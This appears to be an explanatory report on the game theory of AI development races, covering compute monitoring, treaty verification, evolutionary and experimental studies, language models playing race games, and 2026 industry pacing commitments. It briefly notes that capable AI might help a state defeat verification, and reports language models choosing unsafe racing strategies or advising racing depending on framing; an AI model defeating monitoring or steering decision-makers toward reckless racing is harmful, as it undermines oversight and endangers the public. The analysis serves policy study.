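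*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the start instead of hoping to discover secret data centres. It also warns that very capable AI might help a cheating state defeat the monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests using satellite images alongside other methods, since company publications alone are not reliable enough. Baker and colleagues also treat such images as a supplement. The images can help monitors find a building and follow its construction, but they reveal little about the work inside. Counting chips would not reveal a more efficient algorithm either.

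#### Evaluators inside companies

An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could measure progress more directly than a power meter. Fudenberg and Koh cite the research organisation METR as an example of an evaluator that could shorten the lag between internal development and public knowledge. If models in their example stay internal for 0.8 units of time, defecting is worth 0.406, slightly more than the 0.400 from pacing. If an evaluator revealed the breach after 0.1 units, defecting would be worth only 0.360, and pacing would remain the better choice.

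Evaluators can shorten the lag in detecting a defection only if they see a company's most advanced models and can tell its rivals about a breach. Evaluators who report only to the company's board don't help rivals detect a breach sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to admit outside evaluators. But evaluators at American companies can't observe a Chinese developer, so their reports would help most with an agreement among American companies.

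Even after a quick alarm, the others have to confirm the breach, agree on what it means and restart their own development before they can respond. In Gan's model, a power anomaly found within days would leave most of the 5.7 to 12 months for these steps. But Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a defector with a faster route to a decisive lead might get there before the monitors had clear evidence.

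### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows how long a breach can last when nobody has the right to inspect. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it within Biopreparat, officially a civilian research organisation. In 1979, four years after the treaty took effect, anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The accident aroused suspicion, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. Strong evidence from inside the programme came only in 1989, when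 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, fled to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet side was just as slow to believe in American restraint. The United States had announced the end of its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later recalled believing that it had continued in secret. He changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme sooner and might also have removed one of the reasons for it.

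A large AI project would probably be easier to detect than this case suggests, because a biological weapons laboratory can look like an ordinary medical one and needs far less electricity than a large data centre. The case is a closer parallel to secret work on algorithms, which a small team can do and which insiders are the most likely to reveal. Late detection also harmed the United States less than it might harm an AI developer, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A developer that discovered too late that its rival had been racing might have no comparable deterrent.

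## What learning models, people and language models do in the race

The models so far assume that each developer works out its best choice from the payoffs. Real decision-makers may instead copy whoever is doing well, react to a rival's last move or misjudge the odds. Researchers have studied such behaviour in simulated populations, paid volunteers and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). Much of this work uses the same simple game.

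### A race in rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, have two developers choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. Each round also brings a benefit b from the market, which the two divide in proportion to their speed. If nobody penalises unsafe work, the payoffs for one round are

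R = b/2 − c, S = b/(s + 1) − c, T = sb/(s + 1), P = b/2.

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. Each round is therefore a deadlock, in which unsafe development earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does. Any positive cost of safety makes P larger than R, so developers who look only at the current round have no reason to be safe.

The reason lies in the payoffs over the whole race. The first developer to complete W steps wins a prize, B, and developers who finish together share it. But a developer that has always been unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, or p/2 if it was unsafe half the time.

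When the prize is large and close, what developers earn along the way hardly matters. Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round, so winning sooner is worth more. If each developer gets R = 1 when both are safe, then S = 0, T = 2s(1 − p) and P = s(1 − p). The table uses s = 1.5.

| Risk of setback | T | R | P | S | Game | Strategy that imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
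| 60% | 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Assurance game | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Assurance game | Safe |

### What spreads by imitation

The last column comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy success instead of calculating. Han and colleagues simulate 100 players who race one another in pairs. From time to time, one player compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

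1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in payoff)).

If β is 0, the player copies at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it copies whoever earns more. Players also occasionally try a random strategy, so no strategy disappears for good. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they begin safely and then copy their rival's previous move.

Imitation favours the strategy that does better against an evenly divided population. A safe player facing safe and unsafe rivals equally often averages 1/2, while an unsafe one averages 3s(1 − p)/2. Safety therefore spreads only when

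p > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 78% at s = 1.5. But the developers would do better if all were safe whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation leads them into a race that leaves them all worse off. From 67% upwards the game is an assurance game, but below 78% too much trust is needed for safety to spread from an even split.

Conditional players don't change this result. A conditional player loses half a step in the first round and then matches its unsafe rival's speed, so it never catches up and the rival takes the whole prize. Retaliation works in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model because a small lead brings only a small gain, but here any lead wins the race, so retaliation comes too late. With more than two developers, the dangerous range is wider because one unsafe developer is enough to win the race.

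#### When racing is the better outcome

Han and colleagues find that if the risk is below 33%, developers do better by racing, and regulation to slow them down would reduce welfare. This conclusion assumes first that speed is valuable in itself. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones, and racing gives a higher payoff per round only because they reach the prize in fewer rounds. If we compared total winnings instead, almost any risk of a setback would make safety the better outcome. The conclusion also assumes that welfare means the developers' average payoff. Counting a disaster's harm to the public would make racing worse at every level of risk.

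The results change when the prize is far away and developers earn mainly from each round. If nobody detects unsafe work, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk, so racing is better for them when the risk is below 50%. But the same payoffs imply that conditional safety beats constant unsafe development whenever the risk is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, developers therefore work safely even though they would earn more by racing.

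Part of that excess caution comes from how Han and colleagues assign the risk. A conditional player facing an unsafe rival is also unsafe in nearly every round, yet only the rival can suffer a setback. If both bore the risk, conditional safety would win only when the risk was above 50%, the same threshold above which safety is better for the developers. Copying a rival's moves can therefore work well in a long race for modest gains, but it fails in a short race for a decisive prize.

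### Networks of unequal players

In Han and colleagues' simulations, every player is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues place up to about a thousand players on networks, where each player races against and imitates only its neighbours. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change. On networks where a few players, called hubs, have far more links than the other players, unsafe development is much less common in the short race, although some of the dangerous range remains.

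Hubs matter because a player's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. At a 60% risk, an unsafe hub earns 1.2 from each safe neighbour, but its success encourages those neighbours to copy it, and it then earns only 0.6 from each. A safe hub earns 1 from each neighbour that copies it, so safe hubs are more likely to stay successful and influential. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's payoff by its number of links, the benefit almost disappears.

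A few players committed to safety can have a large effect if they have the most connections. In the short race, making the best-connected players always develop safely sharply reduces unsafe development among the others. In the long race, one such player in a thousand, placed in the most connected position, is enough to make the whole population develop safely in most simulations, including cases where the developers would have earned more by racing.

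These results probably apply better to the thousands of firms that build products with AI than to the handful that develop the most advanced systems. Each leading developer competes directly with all the others, so their network looks more like the original model. A cautious leader might still influence its rivals, but only if it remained visibly successful, because players in this model copy those who earn more.

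### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Both participants chose their moves at the same time and then saw each other's choice, earnings, risk and progress.

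The payoffs in each round were the 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6 given above, and the participant who had advanced furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner, or both participants if they tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

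If two participants always chose safe development, each could expect 50 units from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 in total. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect 68 before accounting for the risk. The table shows the expected totals for participants who made the same choice throughout, and how often people chose unsafe development from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | T: unsafe against safe | R: both safe | P: both unsafe | S: safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
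|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56% |

Over the whole race, the 10% version is still a deadlock, while the 60% and 90% versions are assurance games. In the 60% version, a participant limited to these two strategies should develop safely if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will. In the 90% version, 3% confidence is enough. Yet participants chose unsafe development equally often in the 60% and 90% versions.

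One reason may be that participants could change course, which made a brief sprint tempting even where constant racing was not. A participant who is unsafe in one round and safe in the other eight, against a rival who is always safe, wins by half a step. Even in the 90% version, that participant's risk is only 10% and their expected total is about 99, compared with 59 from mutual safety.

#### What the participants responded to

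Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. The results didn't support it. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either.

People chose unsafe development more often when the risk was 10% than at either higher level. But the researchers added the 10% group only after seeing that people behaved differently from their original model. About 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant after accounting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, so it is only weak evidence that a lower risk makes people race more.

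The rival's previous move was a better predictor. When a participant had just been safe, their odds of choosing unsafe development were about 80% higher if the rival had just been unsafe. In a separate analysis that allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the odds are only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect differences in risk-taking between pairs.

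The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This association is significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just been unsafe while their rival was safe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes.

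They also fit an evolutionary model to the results, adding a strategy that begins unsafely and then copies the rival. The model matches people's behaviour only if imitation is very noisy. At the best-fitting β of 0.01, a player copies a strategy that earns 30 units more than their own only 57% of the time. With more reliable imitation, the model predicts almost universal unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%, which is very different from what people did.

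#### A private risk is not a shared disaster

In the experiment, a setback harmed only the participant who suffered it, and the loser of the race was always safe from one. At a maximum risk of 90%, a participant who began safely and then matched an always-unsafe rival could expect to earn 16.6 by staying half a step behind, while the rival could expect about 12 from winning. A company or state that lets a reckless rival win is not protected in this way if the rival's AI causes a disaster for everyone.

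If a setback wiped out both participants' earnings, then at a 90% chance of a setback the payoff from holding back alone would fall from 5.4 to 0.5, and fear would rise from 1.4 to 6.3. The confidence needed to be safe would rise from 3% to 12%. In this respect, the experiment gave people more reason to hold back than a real race would. But they risked only a few pounds, while a decision-maker could lose far more than the prize in a real disaster. The experiment therefore can't show whether companies and states would be more or less cautious than its participants.

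This experiment also provides little evidence about breaking an agreement, because the participants couldn't talk or make promises. Each decided alone, within two minutes, whereas companies and governments have advisers, rules and internal opponents. The experiment can show that many people take large risks when they can see a rival and there is a prize for finishing first, even though steady mutual restraint would pay far more than steady racing.

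The experiment varied the risk but not the arrangements between the rivals. Splitting the prize equally whoever won would test cooperative development more directly. At a maximum risk of 60%, a lone safe participant would then expect 55.4 instead of 5.4, more than the 27.2 from joining the race. A single unsafe round against a safe rival would yield about 56, less than the 59 from both staying safe. In theory, sharing would thus remove both the fear of being the only safe participant and the temptation to sprint against a safe rival. It is less certain that people would respond to sharing, since they hardly responded to the difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%.

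### Language models in the same game

Language models are cheaper to test than people, and governments or companies may come to rely on their advice. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven of them play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices varied widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
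| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People and models can have similar averages but behave differently. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while most models kept to a few. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which matches the calculated payoffs much more closely than people's choices did. In races with three to five players, the two models tested did not become steadily more reckless as rivals were added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

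The researchers told some language models how their company's executive felt about risk. Changing this description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The designers of a simulated race can therefore largely determine its result with a small change to the instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. So a sensible-looking series of moves is not good evidence that a model understands its incentives.

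#### The same payoffs with and without a story

Cobben and colleagues turned their catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. They gave these to 15 language models, each playing both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. They did so in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of assurance games and 77% of games of chicken. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the rate ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

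The result for assurance games is the most relevant to an agreement that has already removed the temptation to defect. The models missed the best outcome in these games 43% of the time, even though the only remaining reason to defect was fear that others would. Some models did much better than others.

The models' choices also depend on how the game is described. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time. Their restraint in the full scenarios may come from what they have learned about weapons, medicine or elections rather than from analysis of the game. A model that recommends restraint to one government might recommend racing to another that describes the same choice as a table of numbers.

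Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models about arrangements meant to help the two sides cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In games of chicken, contracts increased the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that expected the other side to yield often pressed ahead. The models only read descriptions of these arrangements, so the results don't show whether a real mediator or contract would work.

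### War games

In a war game, people play governments and companies in a crisis. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues apply the method to AI in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). Players can bargain, bluff and form alliances, none of which was possible in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. War games are therefore good for finding moves that a model with two choices leaves out, such as a company defying its own government.

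War games are less useful for estimating how often an agreement would fail. The organisers usually decide how quickly AI advances and how dangerous it is, so their assumptions help to determine whether defecting benefits a player. Each game also takes many people several hours, which makes it hard to repeat the same situation often enough to isolate one cause. And players who risk a race don't suffer the disaster it may cause.

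## Making a promise not to race credible

Unlike the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, companies and governments can promise in advance not to race. Such a promise may change what a rival expects or the payoffs of the developer that makes it.

### What words alone can do

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a bare promise doesn't change the payoffs, so both developers still do better by racing. If the other developer believes the promise, its incentive to race even grows slightly. When a promise raises p, the probability that its maker will hold back, from 40% to 60%, the other developer's gain from racing rises from 1.4 to 1.6.

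If T is 2, the game is an assurance game, and a developer should hold back once p exceeds 1/2. The same promise now changes the developer's choice from racing to restraint. If each developer believes the other, neither gains by breaking its word.

Even in this game, a promise not to race is weak evidence of what a developer intends. A developer that has decided to race gets 2 if its rival holds back but only 1 if its rival also races, so it has a reason to make the same promise as a sincere developer.

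A deposit that a developer loses only if it breaks its promise works better than a fee for making the promise. Suppose a rival may be cautious, with T (its payoff from racing while others hold back) at 2, or reckless, with T at 5. If others believe its promise and hold back, the cautious developer keeps its word and its payoff rises from 1 to 3, while the reckless one races and its payoff rises from 1 to 5. The reckless developer would therefore pay a higher fee to be believed, so a fee doesn't necessarily make the promise more credible. An honest developer gets its deposit back, and if the deposit is larger than 2, even the reckless developer does better by keeping its word.

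In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops racing. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. At high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is the type that never stops, so halving those odds cuts the chance to about a quarter of what it was. Faster monitoring can do harm at intermediate trust, because a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when monitoring is fast enough.

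### Five ways to back a promise

| Device | Payoff it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or deposit | Lowers T, and also P if both pay when both race | Someone who can detect a breach and collect |
| Reward for safe conduct | Raises R, and also S if it doesn't depend on the rival | Someone who keeps paying while everyone behaves |
| Conditional promise | Replaces S with P once a breach is visible | Fast information about the rival |
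| Assurance contract | Removes the risk of S until enough developers sign | Enough signatures, then enforcement |
| Irreversible step | Lowers the developer's own T | Proof that the developer can't undo it |

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a deposit of more than 2 removes the temptation to defect if inspectors catch every breach. If they catch only 40%, the deposit must exceed 5. A deposit is more effective if the partner left behind receives the money. With certain detection and a deposit of 2.5, the defector's payoff T falls from 5 to 2.5 and the partner's payoff S rises from 0 to 2.5, so holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

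A reward of more than 2 for holding back would also be enough, but somebody has to provide it whenever developers behave well, whereas a penalty that deters everyone requires only monitoring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a reward that comes from the labour market. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and by his own account those companies then take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic also induces others to race by racing itself.

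A developer that promises to slow down if its rival does is exposed to S only until it notices a breach. If it notices immediately, the rival has to choose between mutual restraint and a mutual race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. But two developers may both make this promise and each wait for the other to start. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of a scheme that ties pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities:

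- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree together to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

With a shared auditor, nobody has to move first, because one test result tells every developer to stop.

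An assurance contract binds nobody until enough developers have signed. Suppose all five leading developers must sign, and each gets 3 if all hold back and 1 if all race. A developer loses nothing by signing if another refuses, and its signature may bring the contract into force. If four signatures are enough, the fifth developer may prefer not to sign and to race while the others hold back. Requiring all five removes that option but lets any one of them block the contract. Once the contract is in force, developers are again tempted to break it, so it still needs a penalty.

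The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up some of its options, as long as others can see it has done so. A developer that sold its spare chips, for example, would have less to gain from breaking its promise later. In an assurance game, its rival should then hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race and leave the developer with S, so both have to give up options at the same time or take turns in small steps. In chicken, irreversible steps can instead favour racing, because a developer that commits itself to racing, perhaps through data centre contracts it can't cancel, may force its rival to yield.

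### Penalties and rewards in the race game

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds penalties and rewards to the race in which unsafe developers advance s steps per round and safe ones advance one. Some safe developers punish a rival that has just played an unsafe round by slowing it down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. Others reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for instance by lending it staff. Developers that punish or reward a rival also lose some of their own speed.

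Suppose that the prize is large, the race has many steps, and punishment slows both players by x. If the unsafe player still finishes, it takes longer to win the prize and so earns less per round. Safety then spreads by imitation when the risk of a setback, p, satisfies

p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

If x reaches s, neither player can advance and the unsafe player never collects the prize. For rewards, let k be the speed a player gains from its rival's reward minus the speed it gives up to reward the rival. The condition is then

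p > 1 − (1 + k)/(3s).

With s at 1.5, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| x for a penalty, or k for a reward | Safety spreads under a penalty if the risk exceeds | Safety spreads under a reward if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 44% |

At a 60% risk, the game starts as a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0.6 and S = 0. A slowdown of just over 0.25 brings T below R, which removes temptation. But fear is still 0.6, and safety doesn't spread until the slowdown exceeds 1. A penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable may therefore be too small to stop a race among developers who distrust one another.

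Penalties can work in this model even if they slow the punisher as much as the offender, but they can leave developers worse off when they slow the offender far more. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 steps a round to slow its rival by 1. The punisher then advances 0.7 steps a round and the offender only 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. Safe development then spreads even at a 20% risk, where two unsafe developers would average 1.2 each and two safe ones only 1. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. As in their earlier work, they count only the developers' own payoffs, so the lost speed isn't necessarily a loss to the public.

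Rewards don't suppress speed when risk is low, but they help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Players who give rewards remain rare because they lose out to safe players who accept rewards and give nothing back. Punishers have a milder problem, since players who would never punish do just as well as they do while everyone is safe. Once these non-punishers become common, unsafe players can return.

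Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and that penalties work better when the risk is clearly high. Given what they leave out, the case for rewards under uncertainty is weaker for AI that could harm everyone than for a product whose failure mainly harms its maker.

### Promises that only bind those who make them

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe work only when the risk is high, but it may not know the risk in time. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead models a voluntary agreement between players. Before each race, two players can agree to develop safely, and the agreement stands only if both accept. If a player accepts and then develops unsafely, its partner may slow it down. A player who openly refuses can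 race without punishment.

The most important strategy is to sign, keep the promise and punish a partner who breaks it, but to race against anyone who refuses to sign. Two players who use this strategy both get R, but when one of them meets an open racer, both are unsafe and get P. Ignoring the cost of signing, this strategy is therefore better than open racing whenever R exceeds P. At s = 1.5, this happens when the risk is above 33%. Without promises or penalties, safety spreads only when the risk is above 78%.

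In the simulations, open racers dominate at low risk and signers who punish dominate at intermediate risk. At high risk, most players develop safely without signing anything. Promises thus prevent much of the dangerous racing without slowing developers when racing gives all of them a higher payoff.

The results depend on punishing players who sign the promise and then cheat. If slowing a cheat by 1 also slows the punisher by 1, some cheats survive. Some signers keep their promise but leave the punishing to others, which also helps cheats. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results. The institution doesn't lose ground in the race by punishing, but it is less effective when its penalty is weaker.

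This result is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, players in the model don't have to estimate the risk, because they copy whichever strategy has earned more. Developers could learn this way from setbacks that happen often and harm one developer at a time, but not from a catastrophe that happens once and ends the race. Second, the agreement needs a partner or regulator that can sharply slow a developer that cheats. A supplier of chips or cloud computing might have that power, but a rival laboratory usually doesn't.

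### What AI companies have promised

The main public commitments of 2026 differ in what they require and in who could tell whether a company had kept them.

| Commitment | What it promises | On what condition | Who can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks by Hassabis and Amodei, January | Support for a pause | All competitors pause | Nobody, since there are no terms | Embarrassment |
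| Anthropic's revised policy, February | A pause in some circumstances | Anthropic has a significant lead | Mainly Anthropic | Loss of reputation |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | No restraint by developers | None | Not applicable | None |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges, September | Access for outside evaluators | None | The evaluators | Loss of reputation |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews | Voluntary | Auditors and boards | No legal penalty |
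| Anthropic's measures, November | A training delay and a 14-day wait | Anthropic decides when the delay ends | Mainly Anthropic | Loss of reputation, and some legal risk |

#### From January to July

At the World Economic Forum in January, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer this, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* opens with these remarks as a sign that the firms face a coordination problem. The remarks are good evidence against deadlock, in which developers would rather race than all hold back. But they don't show whether the firms are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

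In February, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This condition protects Anthropic from S, because a developer that is far ahead can pause without being overtaken. But it permits racing when the leading developers are close, which is when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts safety most. It also gives rivals little reason to slow down, since Anthropic's promise no longer applies once they catch up. The change shows that a policy does little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

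According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories of the July letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The letter wasn't a promise to slow down, but such tools would make it easier for developers to check each other's conditional promises.

#### The September pledges and the accord

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in early September Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Amodei then proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, check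 whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to adopt the same approach at OpenAI. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he acknowledged that shifting focus to safety would have a downside. Neither company promised to develop more slowly. The evaluators matter mainly because they could make a later promise to slow down easier to check.

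Elon Musk, who heads xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse, but it could make racing harder to deter. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer new models stay hidden, the larger the lead a defector can build before its rival responds.

Evaluators have since started work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, which found that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Rivals need this kind of information to judge a company's pace. But thezvi argues that the labs are giving evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

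The White House accord of 29 September involves more companies than the other commitments. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* lists President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI as participants, and notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Outside auditors may make breaches more embarrassing, but the accord sets no limit on how fast a company can develop AI. It therefore does little to reduce T, the payoff from racing alone.

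#### Limits and delays since October

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A single number could give developers the clear stopping point they need to keep a common pace, but later training might make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, so developers have no limit to break yet. Altman supported the idea, though The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had warned in October that it would be hard to get every leading developer to agree.

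Anthropic's measures of 30 November are more specific. The company is delaying its next main training run from November to January. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is giving up time and staff it could have used to build more capable models, but it can reverse most of these steps.

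Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place. Going public may therefore have made Anthropic's statements about its past conduct more credible, but it doesn't stop the company from changing its plans.

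The length of the wait is another problem. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days inadequate. If self-improving AI goes through six more generations, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would bring the total to 360 to 540 days.

Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the authorities stop the training or release of models that fell short of safety standards. If enforced effectively, it would lower T for every American developer at the same time, so none would have to trust its domestic rivals to follow its example.

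### Whether a common promise protects incumbents

Critics object that rules on the pace of AI would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, traces this concern to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. Large companies can afford auditors and compliance staff more easily than new companies can. If the leaders all slow down, they can also spend less on research while still selling their existing models.

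These advantages raise R for reasons unrelated to safety. They make an agreement easier to sustain because its members benefit from keeping it, but the agreement may then last even if it does little for anyone else.

Lawfare discusses Amodei's reply that the rules can exempt smaller companies unlikely to build the most advanced models. He points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, parts of which apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Startups dispute that these thresholds spare them the extra work.

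Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy suggests another reply to the objection. It restrains only firms that have reached the frontier, while a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. This common pace erodes the leaders' advantage, although it also stops a newcomer from overtaking them. The objection is stronger against a licence that every developer must obtain before starting, or an agreement that covers prices, customers or the release of ordinary products. Companies can limit their most dangerous research without settling any of those commercial matters.

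## When a rival stays outside the agreement

An agreement restrains only its members, so a capable developer outside it can continue at full speed while they hold back. Even members who trust one another completely must still decide how much they can risk slowing down.

### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a coalition of developers has a lead of G over an outsider, where G counts months of development at full speed. If the coalition moves at speed a and the outsider at a higher speed v, the lead shrinks by v − a each month, so the outsider catches up after

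G / (v − a) months.

An outsider developing at full speed (v = 1) closes the coalition's twelve-month lead in twelve months if the coalition stops completely, twenty-four months if it develops at half speed, and forty-eight months if it develops at three-quarters speed.

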